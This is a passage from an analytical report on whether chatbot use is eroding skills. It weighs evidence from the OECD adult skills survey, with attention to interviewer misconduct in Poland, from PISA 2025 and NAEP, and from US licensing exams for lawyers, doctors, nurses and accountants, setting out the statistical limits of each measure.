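Poland's literacy score fell by 30.9 points, more than half a standard deviation, and its numeracy score fell by 20.8 points. The share of adults below Level 2 in literacy, who struggle with longer texts, rose from 18.8% to 39%. A real loss of this size would be a serious national problem, and larger than almost anything that could be expected from the AI trials.

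In *Did Illiteracy Double in Poland?*, Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś (2026), of Poland's Educational Research Institute, investigated whether the way the survey was carried out could partly explain the fall in scores. They say that changes in the population don't explain it. Poland became more educated over the period, and scores fell even among younger and better-educated people. Oddly, the survey's sample shows no rise in the share of graduates, but adjusting the weights for education changes Poland's average by only about 2 points.

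The tablet records how long people take over each question and what they do on the screen. Between the two editions, the share of very rapid responses in the literacy test rose from 0.4% to 6.2%. The share of questions left unanswered rose from 5.6% to 14.2%, while the share of wrong answers fell only slightly, from 32.5% to 31.4%. So the main change was that people skipped more questions, and many seem not to have tried very hard. On the opening questions, the fastest tenth of participants scored about 30 points lower than the rest.

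Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś then compared interviewers who had worked in the same locality, because some interviewers work in richer or better-educated places than others. Differences between these interviewers accounted for 15% to 18% of the variation in scores, equivalent to a standard deviation of 15 to 22 points. They accounted for only 1% to 3% of the variation in participants' recorded characteristics, so it is unlikely that some interviewers happened to visit more capable people.

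The OECD had already identified some of those responsible by looking for tests that people had rushed through or left largely blank, and for highly educated, native-born people who had failed the easy opening questions. In Poland, many of these cases came from nine interviewers, who had carried out 774 of the country's 5,014 interviews.

The evidence of misconduct was stronger for six of the nine. Some had reported an implausible number of interviews in a single day. Others had made no recordings or collected no phone numbers, which made their work hard to check, and one had falsified seven cases. The OECD deleted the test answers from the six interviewers' remaining 559 cases, about a ninth of the Polish sample, and estimated the respondents' scores from their questionnaires alone. It kept suspicious cases scattered among other interviewers because it had no objective way to decide who had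 made a reasonable effort. It marks Poland's results with a warning.

Nobody knows how much of the 31-point decline is real. Sitek and Chyl-Tanaś still regard it as a substantive finding, but say they can't determine how much each factor contributed. They also cite calculations in Poland's national report in which the size of the decline depends on how analysts treat the rapid responses.

The OECD found clusters of suspicious cases in Israel, Lithuania, New Zealand, the Slovak Republic and Spain, as well as in Poland. These include three of the four countries where literacy fell by more than 20 points (Poland, Lithuania and New Zealand, but not Korea). This overlap is a reason to be wary of the largest declines, but it doesn't prove that poor interviewing caused them, since Spain's score was stable.

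A loss caused by AI could look much the same. In the fractions experiments described earlier, people who had used an AI assistant skipped more problems once it was taken away. If participants skip more questions in 2032, the cause may be weaker skills, less patience after years of instant answers, or interviewers rushing to finish. Analysts can't tell which from the average score. Records of timing and screen activity could help, but the Polish researchers found that even with these they couldn't fully separate careless interviewers from careless participants.

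### The smallest fall the survey could detect

The standard error of a change between two editions has three parts: the sampling error of the first edition, the sampling error of the second, and the linking error. The questions that appear in both editions tie the two scales together, but not perfectly. A score of 235 in the new edition might correspond to 232 or 238 in the old one. The OECD treats this as one unknown shift that is the same for every country and at every level of skill. It puts the linking error at 3.27 points for literacy and 2.95 for numeracy. The parts combine as follows:

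**Standard error of the change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + linking error²)**

Linking error alone makes the survey's minimum detectable change at least 9.2 points for literacy (2.8 × 3.27) and 8.3 points for numeracy. It also explains why the threshold for statistical significance is high, since a change in literacy must exceed 6.4 points (1.96 × 3.27) even with no other source of error.

France's published results also give an upper limit. Its fall of 6.7 points was significant, so the standard error of the change can't have been more than 6.7 ÷ 1.96, or about 3.4 points. France's minimum detectable change is therefore between 9.2 and 9.6 points, more than six times the loss in the starting case. If average literacy in France really fell by 1.5 points, the survey would have only about a 6% chance of finding a significant decline, compared with 2.5% if nothing had changed.

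If a fifth of adults used AI heavily and half of their loss carried over, they would have to lose 1.7 standard deviations to produce a fall of 9.4 points. The largest loss in the trials was 0.74. But the survey would easily detect losses as large and as widespread as those in the Chinese county.

A bigger sample would hardly help. If the OECD tested every adult in France, the minimum detectable change would fall only to 9.2 points. Averaging many countries' results wouldn't help much either, because the same unknown shift affects them all.

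Comparing groups within the same edition does help. If the new scale runs 3 points too low, it does so for both accountants and bricklayers, and the gap between them is unaffected. The OECD therefore leaves out linking error when it reports changes in gaps, such as the one between men and women. The same reasoning applies when comparing one country's change with another's.

| Comparison between two editions | Linking error | Minimum detectable change in literacy |
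|---|---|---|
| Average in France | Included | 9.2 to 9.6 points |
| Average in France if every adult took the test | Included | 9.2 points |
| Change in France minus the change in another country | Cancels | About 4 points |
| Gap between two groups of occupations in one country | Cancels | About 8 points |
| The same gap, averaged over 27 countries | Cancels | About 1.6 points |

The third row assumes that the other country's sampling error is no larger than France's. The last two rows assume that each country's sample in each edition includes 1,000 people in occupations with high AI exposure and 2,500 in other occupations. They also assume simple random sampling, so the true figures would be somewhat higher.

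The 4-point threshold for detecting a difference between countries accounts only for chance. Countries' literacy scores drifted apart by up to 46 points in a decade without AI, so a 5-point difference between a country that uses a lot of AI and one that uses little could have causes other than AI.

### Comparing occupations

The survey records people's jobs in detail, using an international classification, so researchers could compare occupations where AI now does much of the reading and writing with those where it does little.

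If half of the workers in the exposed occupations used AI heavily and nobody in the other occupations did, the exposed workers' average score would fall by about 4 points relative to the others, assuming the same loss and carry-over as in the starting case. A fall of that size would probably not be detectable in one country's data, but it should be in data from 27 countries.

Changes in who works in an occupation over ten years also weaken the comparison. If AI makes a job easier, employers may hire less skilled people for it, and the average would then fall even though no one had lost any skill. Exposed jobs also employ many graduates, whose literacy had already fallen in 13 countries before AI arrived and had risen only in Finland. One likely reason for the decline is that universities now admit a wider range of students. A further fall among graduates after 2023 might just continue that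 trend.

The comparison also assumes that linking error cancels out. If the next edition adds more questions set in digital environments, office workers might find them easier than builders do. The gap between their scores would then change because of the test, even if their skills had not changed.

### Following a generation

The survey tests different people each time, but it can still follow a generation. The OECD compares people who were 44 to 54 in the first edition with people who were 55 to 65 in the second, leaving out recent immigrants. This generation's literacy score fell by 11 points in the Flemish part of Belgium and by around 40 in Korea and Poland. Younger people often improved. In nine countries, those who were 16 to 23 in 2012 had clearly higher scores at 27 to 34.

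Tracking the same birth cohort across editions measures deskilling more closely than the national average does, because the average also changes as older people leave the age range and school-leavers enter it. Skills fade with age anyway, so researchers would have to test whether people who reach their late fifties in 2033 have lost more than the previous generation had by the same age. That comparison spans three editions and includes two linking errors. If the next linking error is as large as the last, the minimum detectable change is at least 13 points.

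The youngest participants would be more informative about never-skilling. People aged 16 to 24 in 2033 were between 5 and 13 when ChatGPT appeared, so many of them will have had AI for most of their schooling. Comparing the change in this age group's scores with the change among older adults in the same edition removes the linking error but not the effect of school reforms. Young people's scores in England rose between the first two editions, during a decade in which the government raised the age for leaving education or training to 18 and made more teenagers continue with English and mathematics.

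### Whether the survey records AI use

The OECD wrote the questionnaire for the latest edition before ChatGPT existed. NCES's list of its topics includes the skills people use at work, but not AI. The survey asks about the use of computers and other digital devices, but the OECD changed those questions so much between editions that most of the answers can't be compared.

The lack of a question about AI mattered little in 2023, because few people had used chatbots long enough for it to affect their skills. If the next edition also lacks one, researchers would have to infer AI use mainly from occupation, though people in the same job can use AI very differently. Countries could add the question themselves without waiting for the OECD. The latest edition let each country add up to five minutes of its own questions, and the United States included 21 questions on financial literacy in place of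 an optional section on social and emotional skills.

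## School tests: PISA 2025 and the US National Assessment

School test results come out much sooner than results from the survey of adults. In September 2026 the OECD published the 2025 results of its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds. It is the first large school test since chatbots spread to include questions about how pupils use them. Reading scores fell steeply, and pupils who use chatbots for tasks such as summarising texts scored about 20 points lower in science than pupils who don't.

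Neither result shows that AI caused a loss. Half of the past decade's fall in reading happened before chatbots, and reading held up better than average in the places where pupils most often use AI to draft their assignments. AI could still account for a few points of the latest fall. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) offers less evidence so far, and three changes to the test, all made at once, will make its next results hard to compare with earlier ones.

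### Ten years of PISA scores

More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took part in PISA 2025. They sat a two-hour test on a computer at school, so the scores measure unassisted performance. PISA doesn't count towards pupils' grades, so they don't revise for it, but they also have little reason to try hard.

In the average OECD country, the 90th-percentile science score is 258 points above the 10th-percentile score, which implies a standard deviation of about 100. According to OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, pupils of this age gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, though estimates range from about 10 points in Serbia to about 25 in the United Kingdom.

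| OECD average | 2015 to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 | 2015 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −14 points | −14 | −28 |
| Mathematics | −13 | −9 | −22 |
| Science | −4 | −3 (not significant) | −7 |

The first column is the difference between the other two. Reading scores fell as much in the last three years as in the previous seven. Thomas (2026), in *Teen reading slumps to worst this century*, reports a fall from a peak of 501 in 2012 to 466 in 2025. Mathematics scores, by contrast, stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply.

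Science is "stable" only in the sense that its 3-point fall wasn't statistically significant. That implies a standard error of at least 1.3 points, even allowing for rounding, and therefore a minimum detectable change of at least 3.6 points. The score is an average across 35 countries with thousands of pupils in each, so most of the uncertainty probably comes from linking error, which also limits the adult survey. The starting case in the earlier calculation, a loss of 0.03 standard deviations, would be 3 points here. The science results are good evidence against a loss as large as the one in reading, but they can't rule out a loss of a few points.

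### What pupils said about AI

The OECD asked pupils how often they use chatbots to summarise a text they had to read, to do preliminary research on a new topic, to draft texts for writing assignments, and "to help me learn". On average across OECD countries, 46% use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, and about one in five uses AI for schoolwork almost every day. 14% never or almost never use it for any of the four purposes.

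OECD's *Student school life and beyond* compares these answers with science scores:

| Purpose | Frequency | Science scores |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising, researching or drafting | Never or almost never | About 20 points above users |
| Summarising or researching | Monthly to twice a week | Above both rarer users and daily users |
| Helping them learn | Weekly | Level with non-users |
| Helping them learn | Daily, or twice a month or less | Below non-users |

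Moderate users have a smaller advantage over other users when it comes to drafting. These figures are averages, and results differ widely between countries. Pupils who regularly had AI draft their texts scored 29 points lower than other pupils in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand, but 21 points higher in Macao and 24 points higher in Thailand.

A gap of 20 points is 0.2 standard deviations, at the lower end of the losses in the classroom trials where AI supplied answers. The PISA comparison is much weaker and doesn't confirm the trial results, because the trials assigned AI at random, while PISA pupils chose whether to use it. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, acknowledges in *PISA 2025* (2026) that struggling pupils may be more likely to rely on AI. A pupil who can't follow a textbook chapter, for example, has more reason to ask for a summary of it.

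Much of the gap in scores between pupils who use AI and those who don't seems to come from which pupils choose to use it. If AI use caused the gap, scores would fall steadily as use rose, but pupils who use AI for summaries or research once or twice a year score lower than those who use it every week. Using AI so rarely can't reduce anyone's learning much, so these occasional users must differ from non-users in some other way.

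Family background doesn't explain the gap either. Non-users tend to come from poorer families and frequent users from richer ones, which on its own would put the users ahead. The important differences are probably ones the questionnaire measures badly or not at all, such as how well pupils were doing before they had chatbots and how much they care about doing the work themselves.

Pupils' answers about their AI use may be wrong. The education researcher María del Mar Sánchez Vera, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report*, stresses that PISA relies on questionnaires. Nobody observed the pupils using AI. Some may not want to admit that a chatbot writes their essays, others may not remember how often they used one, and others may answer carelessly. Each question offered five frequencies, four of which count as some use, so a pupil who ticks a box at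 random has an 80% chance of being counted as a user. Pupils who rush the questionnaire probably rush the test too, so careless answers could lower users' average score even if AI had no effect.

The greatest weakness is that PISA tested these pupils only once. Without earlier scores, which the study of the Chinese county had, it can't show whether AI users fell behind after they started using it or were already behind.

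The same caution applies to the most encouraging finding, that frequent users of AI for learning scored slightly higher than non-users if their lessons had included judging the quality of AI-generated information. The OECD mentions the benefit of such guidance in its press release. But richer pupils get these lessons more often, and once the analysts allowed for the backgrounds of pupils and schools, those who had practised judging AI output did no better on average than those who hadn't.

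### Could AI have caused the fall in reading?

*New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026), from Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, lists "excessive use of AI" among the factors contributing to the decline. K-12 Dive, a US education news site, reports that researchers are considering AI as a possible explanation.

The timing rules out AI as the main cause of the whole decline. Reading scores peaked around 2012, a decade before the public could use chatbots, and fell 14 points between 2015 and 2022. Schleicher also compares PISA with PIRLS, an international reading test for children of about 10, given in 2016 and 2021. Most of the falls in PISA reading scores followed earlier falls in PIRLS. If the problem was already visible among primary pupils in 2021, it can't have begun with teenagers' use of AI in 2024.

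Still, the latest drop in reading needs an explanation, because it was faster than the earlier ones. Scores fell by about 3 points between 2015 and 2018, 11 between 2018 and 2022, and 14 between 2022 and 2025. The annual loss rose from nearly 3 points in the second period to nearly 5 in the third, even though the second included the worst of the pandemic and some recovery might have been expected afterwards. If scores had kept falling at the 2018–22 rate, they would have dropped by about 8 points between 2022 and 2025, about 6 fewer than they did.

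The formula for national averages can show roughly whether AI could have caused a loss of that size. Suppose that the one in five pupils who use AI almost daily have lost 0.3 standard deviations, and that half of this carries over to the PISA reading test. The average then falls by 3 points. If all of the 46% who use AI weekly to help them learn had lost as much, it would fall by 7. That is almost certainly too high, because many of these pupils ask for explanations, which did little or no harm in most trials. For AI to account for all 14 points, that 46% would have to have lost about 0.6 standard deviations each, which is close to the loss in the Chinese county and well above what most trials found.

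So AI could plausibly have caused a few points of the drop, but the arithmetic can't show that it did.

Science scores fell by only 3 points between 2022 and 2025. A larger fall would be expected if chatbots were doing pupils' schoolwork in every subject, so this counts against the idea that AI has damaged learning in general. It counts less against the narrower idea that pupils read less because AI summarises texts for them, since reading practice would then suffer first. But science questions also involve reading, and the countries with the largest falls in reading tended to have larger falls in science and mathematics too.

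**Evaluating texts.** Schleicher points to large declines in pupils' ability to evaluate information, reflect on it critically and combine several pieces of evidence, which are skills that someone might lose by accepting a chatbot's summary. But in the OECD's more detailed analysis, the particular weakness in evaluating and reflecting dates from 2018–22, largely before chatbots. Pupils have since got worse at simpler tasks too, so over the whole period from 2018 to 2025 success rates fell more evenly across all kinds of task. Questions with long texts contributed strongly to the decline throughout.

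Pupils reported spending about 1.4 hours a day on homework in 2025, 11% less than in 2022. The AI users in the Chinese county also spent less time on each assignment. Homework would take less time if chatbots did part of it, though teachers may also be setting less.

Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among the most advantaged pupils and by 4 among the most disadvantaged. Richer pupils also use AI more often. The timing is also consistent with an effect of AI, because the gap between the two groups grew from 88 points in 2018 to about 93 in 2022, then narrowed to 77 in 2025, after chatbots appeared.

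However, the difference is too large for AI use alone to explain. If heavy users lose 0.3 standard deviations and half of that loss carries over, each scores 15 points lower. A 16-point difference between richer and poorer pupils would require every richer pupil to be a heavy user, every poorer pupil to be a non-user, and the loss to be slightly larger than assumed. The real difference in use is much smaller, since only 14% of all pupils never use AI for schoolwork. Something else must have affected richer pupils more. The OECD suggests that parents who work from home, who are more common in better-off families, may be more relaxed about school attendance.

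### Comparing countries by AI use

Countries with more AI use tend to have lower science scores, but differences in AI use account for only 16% of the variation. The OECD hypothesizes that systems with weaker results may have adopted AI faster to compensate. Data on scores and AI use from a single point in time can't distinguish that explanation from AI use lowering scores.

Changes in scores make a better comparison. Chatbots became publicly available only in late 2022, so almost nobody could have used them before the previous PISA test. Use in 2025 is therefore also the increase since 2022. If AI were driving the fall in reading, scores should have fallen most where pupils use AI most.

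Schleicher names ten places where more than 40% of pupils have AI draft texts for their writing assignments at least once a week. Viet Nam, where the share is highest at 52%, has no comparable reading score for 2022. The other nine do:

| Place | Change in reading, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Philippines | +20 |
| Türkiye | +16 |
| United Arab Emirates | +15 |
| Thailand | +13 |
| Saudi Arabia | +5 |
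| Mongolia | −4 |
| Singapore | −8 |
| Ukrainian regions (17 of 27) | −8 |
| Macao (China) | −9 |
| *OECD average* | *−14* |

All nine did better than the OECD average, and five improved. This is evidence against AI as the main cause, but several of these countries started from low scores and have been catching up for reasons unrelated to AI. The Philippines gained 20 points, for example, but might have gained 25 without chatbots.

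High-scoring Asian and European systems are more alike. Reading fell by 8 points in Singapore and 15 in Korea, which both promote digital learning on a large scale. It fell by 7 in Chinese Taipei, 12 in Estonia and 13 in Japan, where pupils use AI less. Five cases are too few to settle the question, but they show no sign that heavier use goes with a larger fall. A proper analysis would cover all the countries with comparable scores, measure use for each purpose separately, and account for score trends before 2022. Researchers can do this with data the OECD has already collected.

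### Did pupils read less well or try less hard?

A lower score may mean that pupils lack a skill or that they didn't try. The difference matters for AI because people in the fractions experiments gave up more readily after losing their AI assistant. The OECD looked for signs that pupils had become tired or inattentive during the test, but the evidence was mixed.

OECD analysts first compared pupils who took reading in the first hour with those who took it in the second. The OECD assigns the order at random, so the two groups are equally able on average. Pupils who took reading second scored more than 10 points lower across OECD countries, but they also scored lower in earlier years. If shorter attention spans explained the fall in scores since 2018, this gap should have grown. In most countries, scores fell more among pupils who took reading first. The second-hour group had a clearly worse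 trend only in Belgium, Kosovo and Lithuania.

The science test allowed a second check, because a quarter of pupils took a version with three blocks of questions in rotating order. The same questions came at the beginning for some pupils and at the end for others. In most countries pupils did slightly worse on questions at the end. The share of correct answers was more than 4 percentage points lower at the end in Bulgaria, Israel and Thailand, while pupils in Korea and Kenya did better at the end. Countries where pupils tired more did not have larger falls in their scores over time.

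As a third check, the analysts looked at a set of questionnaire items that mixes positive statements, such as "I make friends easily at school", with negative ones, such as "I feel lonely at school". Pupils who give the same answer to every item are contradicting themselves and probably aren't reading. The share who did this was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022.

These checks make it unlikely that pupils are tiring sooner. They are less useful for detecting pupils who rush from the first minute, and more pupils now do. At the start of the reading test, pupils judge simple written statements as quickly and accurately as they can. The share who answered fast and wrong rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025, and the share who read accurately and fluently fell by about 7 percentage points. Another OECD figure, which seems to use a different measure, shows hasty reading nearly doubling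 to 9% over the same period.

Fast wrong answers also became more common in the rest of the reading test, while pupils reached more of the questions at the end. They seem to have guessed where they would once have run out of time. In most countries, pupils also reported making less effort than in 2018 or 2022. The order of the subjects made no difference to the trend, but scores fell more in the later parts of the reading test than in the earlier ones. This suggests that pupils now find long stretches of reading in particular harder or less bearable.

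Some of the measured fall in reading therefore probably reflects less willingness to read carefully. This makes skill erosion harder to detect, because a pupil who could understand a text but won't read it to the end has not lost the skill in the narrow sense, yet may do no better in practice than one who has. Years of instant summaries or short videos might produce such a pupil. The published figures for hasty reading compare 2018 with 2025, so they don't show how much of the rise came after chatbots appeared.

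### Other explanations for the decline

The OECD's own account of the fall in reading covers pupils' attitudes, schools, education systems and wider social changes. It doesn't mention chatbots. It concludes that many small forces pushed in the same direction, and it has evidence for several that began before 2022:

- **Reading habits.** Pupils read fewer books, magazines and newspapers in 2018 than in 2009, and more of them said they read only when they had to. Since 2022, the share who spend over an hour a day on social networks has risen by almost 6 percentage points.
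- **Absence.** The share of fourth-grade pupils who miss school at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.
- **Disruption.** Teachers in lower secondary schools spent 16% of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018.
- **The pandemic.** The pupils who took the 2025 test were 10 or 11 when schools closed. The length of the closures doesn't predict what happened to reading scores, though. Sweden kept its schools open and lost 21 points between 2022 and 2025, whereas Costa Rica closed them for about 20 weeks and its score didn't change significantly.

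Correlations across countries are hard to interpret. Reading scores fell more in countries where more pupils said that others had threatened them (a correlation of −0.63, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), and fell less where curiosity held up (0.54). Both correlations are stronger than the one between AI use and science scores (−0.4). The first does not show that threats between pupils caused most of the worldwide decline in reading, and the weaker correlation with AI use should be treated with at least as much caution.

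A change in the test is unlikely to explain the fall. Reading was a minor subject in 2025, when science was tested in detail, but its framework stayed the same, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*. The OECD also checked for measurement problems and concluded that they were unlikely to have caused the fall. It will be much harder to tell whether changes in the test affected NAEP results.

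### Nine- and 13-year-olds in the United States

NCES, which also runs the American part of the adult survey, conducts two versions of NAEP. The long-term trend assessment tests children of fixed ages with questions that change as little as possible. The main assessment tests children in fixed grades, and its content changes occasionally to keep up with what schools teach. Students take both at school under supervision, so both measure unassisted performance.

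The long-term trend results published in June 2026 showed 9-year-olds doing better than in the previous round and 13-year-olds doing about the same. The previous round for both ages was in 2022, so the comparison covers almost exactly the period in which chatbots spread. Thirteen-year-olds have more homework than 9-year-olds and are more likely to use a chatbot for it. These results are consistent with AI holding the older group back while the younger one recovered from the pandemic.

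The results would look like this without AI too. The 9-year-olds who took the latest test were 4 or 5 when schools closed in March 2020, and most had not started school. Those who took the previous test were about 7 and lost part of the time in which children learn to read. Scores for 9-year-olds should therefore have recovered as a less affected group replaced a badly affected one. The 13-year-olds had no such change, because the pandemic disrupted primary schooling both for those in the latest round, who were 8 or 9 when schools closed, and for those in the previous one, who were 10 or 11.

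The two age groups' scores had also diverged before either the pandemic or chatbots. Between 2012 and 2020, 13-year-olds' scores fell by 3 points in reading and 5 in mathematics, while 9-year-olds' scores hardly changed. Whatever caused that difference may still be affecting scores.

A flat score could hide a loss of skill to AI among 13-year-olds. For example, a 2-point recovery from the pandemic and a 2-point loss from chatbot use would leave the average unchanged. Age is also too crude a substitute for a record of AI use, because almost everything else about a child's schooling changes with age.

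### Why the 2026 results will be hard to read

Pupils in the fourth and eighth grades, aged about 9 and 13, took the main NAEP tests in reading and mathematics in early 2026, and the results are due in early 2027. In some ways they should be the best American evidence so far. The samples are large enough to detect small changes. Falls of 2 points in reading between 2022 and 2024 were statistically significant, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 40. Chatbots had been available to the eighth-graders for more than three years when they took the tests. The results will also provide a check on PISA. *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that American 15-year-olds lost 14 points in reading on that test, while their mathematics and science scores barely moved.

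But the 2026 tests differ from the 2024 tests in three ways, each of which could change the scores even if pupils' abilities stayed the same.

The reading and mathematics tests have new frameworks, which set out the skills each test covers and how much weight each skill gets. A new framework can change the trend in scores as well as their level. For example, if pupils have become worse at following long arguments, a test with more long texts will show a larger fall than one with fewer.

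The devices are also new. Screen size, keyboard and the way a page scrolls affect how easily pupils can find a sentence again or type an explanation. Pupils who already use similar machines in class may have an advantage.

Software will also score written answers that people used to mark. Even if it agrees with human markers most of the time, it could be slightly harsher or more generous on average, and it might treat some answers differently, such as very short or unusually worded ones. Scores could also shift just because today's pupils write differently from those whose answers the developers used to build the system. This would be a particular problem when looking for the effects of AI, because chatbots may well be changing how pupils write.

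The usual remedy is a bridge study, in which randomly chosen pupils take the old version of the test while the rest take the new one. The difference between the groups' scores measures the combined effect of all the changes, and analysts can subtract it from the trend. NCES did this in 2017, when NAEP moved from paper to tablets.

A bridge has its own sampling error. If 10,000 pupils took the old version and many more took the new one, the standard error of the adjustment would be about 0.4 points with simple random sampling (40 ÷ √10,000). This error alone would make the minimum detectable change 1.1 points, close to the 1.2-point loss in the starting case. With 2,500 pupils taking the old version, the minimum detectable change would be 2.2 points. Real samples are drawn by school, and pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another, so the true figures would be higher.

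Even a large bridge study would correct only for the average effect of the changes. If the new devices suit pupils who use chatbots heavily, the adjustment would be right for the country as a whole, but those pupils' scores would understate any decline in their skills. This would also bias comparisons between groups, which are the best way around linking error in the adult survey. To check for this, NCES would have to estimate the effect separately for each group, with far fewer pupils in each.

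A modest rise or fall in early 2027 will therefore be weak evidence about AI. A large fall in reading with stable mathematics would deserve more attention, especially if it also appeared among pupils who took the old version.

### The missing oldest pupils and the next tests

Results from pupils about to leave school would be the most informative, because these pupils have had the most written homework since chatbots became available and will soon take their skills to universities and employers. NAEP last tested twelfth-graders in early 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT appeared. Their scores in both reading and mathematics were 3 points lower than in 2019, but that period includes the whole pandemic. The 2026 round left them out, and their next test is due in 2028. There will therefore be no national results for the classes of 2025, 2026 and 2027, the years when AI use grew fastest.

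The long-term trend assessment doesn't fill the gap, because NCES last gave it to 17-year-olds in 2012. The pandemic stopped the test planned for 2020, and in 2025 the Department of Education cancelled the next one. PISA covers only 15-year-olds, most of whom still have two or three years of school left.

Fourth- and eighth-graders are also due to take NAEP again in 2028. If the frameworks, devices and scoring stay the same, the change from 2026 to 2028 will be much easier to interpret than the change from 2024 to 2026. But pupils will already be using AI at the start of that period, so the comparison could show only whether their skills are improving or declining, not how much they had lost by 2026.

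The next PISA test is in 2029. The remaining 2025 results, on English as a foreign language and on learning in the digital world, will come out in April and May 2027, but the OECD tested both for the first time and has no earlier scores for comparison. OECD's *What is PISA?* explains that the main subject rotates, and in 2029 it will be reading. Pupils will then answer many more reading questions, which should show more precisely which kinds of reading have declined. If the OECD also repeats its four questions about chatbots in the same words, researchers will be able to compare changes in AI use with changes in reading across dozens of countries, but they still won't have two scores for the same pupil. Countries that already test younger pupils could supply the earlier score by linking those records to PISA, to learn how well each 15-year-old could read before chatbots arrived.

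## Professional licensing examinations and supervised university exams

Licensing examinations test people as they enter skilled work, after school tests have stopped. Candidates are supervised and can't use AI, and the results come out within weeks or months. Four large American series, for lawyers, doctors, nurses and accountants, have moved in different directions since 2022. The sharpest recent fall, among nurses in 2025, only returned the pass rate to its pre-pandemic level. These series could reveal a moderate loss of knowledge among beginners, a sign of never-skilling, but they can't reveal deskilling because few people who pass ever take the examination again.

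### How equating works

Examiners write new questions for each sitting, and one paper may be harder than the last. Equating statistically corrects for this, so that a given score means the same in 2026 as in 2022.

Examiners commonly reuse some questions from an old paper in the new one. Suppose last year's candidates got 65% of these shared questions right and 63% of the rest of their paper. This year's candidates also get 65% of the shared questions right, but only 60% of the rest. The two groups seem equally able, so the new questions must be harder, and the examiners give this year's 60% the score that 63% earned last year. If this year's candidates had got only 62% of the shared questions right, the examiners would conclude that this group was weaker, and the average score would fall.

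Equating has its own error, similar to linking error. It corrects only for difficulty, not for changes in who takes the examination, and it works poorly when a redesigned paper tests different things. If questions leak, candidates who have already seen the shared questions do well on them, so examiners overestimate both the group's ability and the difficulty of the new questions, and everyone's score comes out too high. Chatbots could add to this problem if candidates type in the questions they remember and pass the answers on.

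### Four series

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar examination, July average score | — | 142.4 or lower | 140.5 | 141.8 | 142.4 | 140.7 |
| Medicine, Step 1, % passing | 98 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 93 | — |
| Medicine, Step 3, % passing | 98 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 96 | — |
| Nursing, % passing | 87 | 80 | 89 | 91 | 87 | 87 (January to March) |
| Accountancy, financial reporting, % passing | — | 44 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 43 (January to June) |

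The medical rows cover first-time candidates from US schools that grant the MD degree, with Canadian schools included until 2024. The nursing row covers first-time candidates educated in the US.

Average scores are more useful than pass rates, which barely move when nearly everyone passes. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's ability falls by 0.2 standard deviations, a pass rate of 98% drops by about 1 percentage point and a pass rate of 43% by about 8.

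**Law.** The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) is a six-hour exam of 200 multiple-choice questions on applying legal principles to sets of facts. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes it, and most states use it to admit lawyers. The July average rose by 1.3 points in 2024, according to *Bar Pass Rates Rise for July 2024 Exam*, an article on Legal.io. NCBE (2025) reported that the 2025 average was the highest July figure since 2013, excluding the unusual sittings of 2020. In 2026 the average fell by 1.7 points, erasing almost all of the gain since 2023.

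Assuming MBE scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that fall is about 0.11 standard deviations. With some 45,000 candidates a year, the minimum detectable change from sampling error alone is only 0.3 points, so chance differences in who took the test are unlikely to explain the fall. NCBE (2026) also checked two confounds. The share of likely first-time candidates fell only from 77% to 76%. Ten jurisdictions had left the MBE, but past averages are nearly identical with or without them.

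Most of the first-time candidates in July 2026 probably started law school in autumn 2023, which makes them the first class with chatbots available throughout a three-year degree. A fall in that class's scores fits never-skilling, but the previous class, which had chatbots for all but the first few months, produced the best July average in over a decade. NCBE regards the 2026 average as consistent with the past five years, and one lower score does not establish a trend. Results on NCBE's separate ethics examination also vary between sittings. Compared with a year earlier, its average rose by 3.5 points in March 2026 and fell by 0.9 in August, according to NCBE's *News & Resources*.

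State pass rates are harder to interpret because states change the pass mark. FindLaw notes that five states lowered it in 2023 and that pass rates then rose in Utah, Idaho, Pennsylvania and Arizona. The mix of candidates also affects average scores. California did not use the MBE in February 2025, and NCBE (2026) warns that this limits comparison with the February 2026 average of 131.2.

The series is also about to end. *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (NCBE, 2026) reports that 2,640 people completed the first NextGen examination in July 2026. The new examination concentrates on skills and has a new scale, from 500 to 750. NCBE reports one overall score and no separate scores by question type, so outsiders can't use the multiple-choice part to continue the old series. Forty-nine jurisdictions plan to take part in the rollout,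 which runs until February 2028. Washington had to cancel its first sitting because of hardware problems. *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* (Hill, 2026) reports that 171 people took a makeup examination in September and that others could choose admission without an examination.

**Medicine.** Step 1 is one of three computer-based parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Most of the fall in its pass rate came between 2020 and 2022, before chatbots were widely used, according to USMLE's *Performance Data*. Students also stopped receiving a numerical score for Step 1 in 2022, so they had less reason to study beyond what a pass requires.

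The 2025 recovery came while AI use was growing quickly. Part of the recovery could be an artefact of USMLE moving Canadian schools out of the US group that year. But the first-time pass rate also rose from 86% to 89% at osteopathic schools, a separate group of American medical schools that the change did not affect.

Step 2 CK, which tests clinical knowledge, has a published average score as well as a pass rate. Elite Medical Prep's *Scoring the USMLE Step 2 CK*, which reproduces official figures, gives an average of 249 for 2023–24, and USMLE's *Step 2 CK Score Report* (2026) gives 250 for the following year, with a standard deviation of 15. About 22,000 people from MD schools take the exam for the first time each year, so the minimum detectable change given sampling error is about 0.4 points, or 0.03 standard deviations, which is as small as the loss in the starting case. But the averages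 are published in whole points, and rounding could hide a loss of 0.4.

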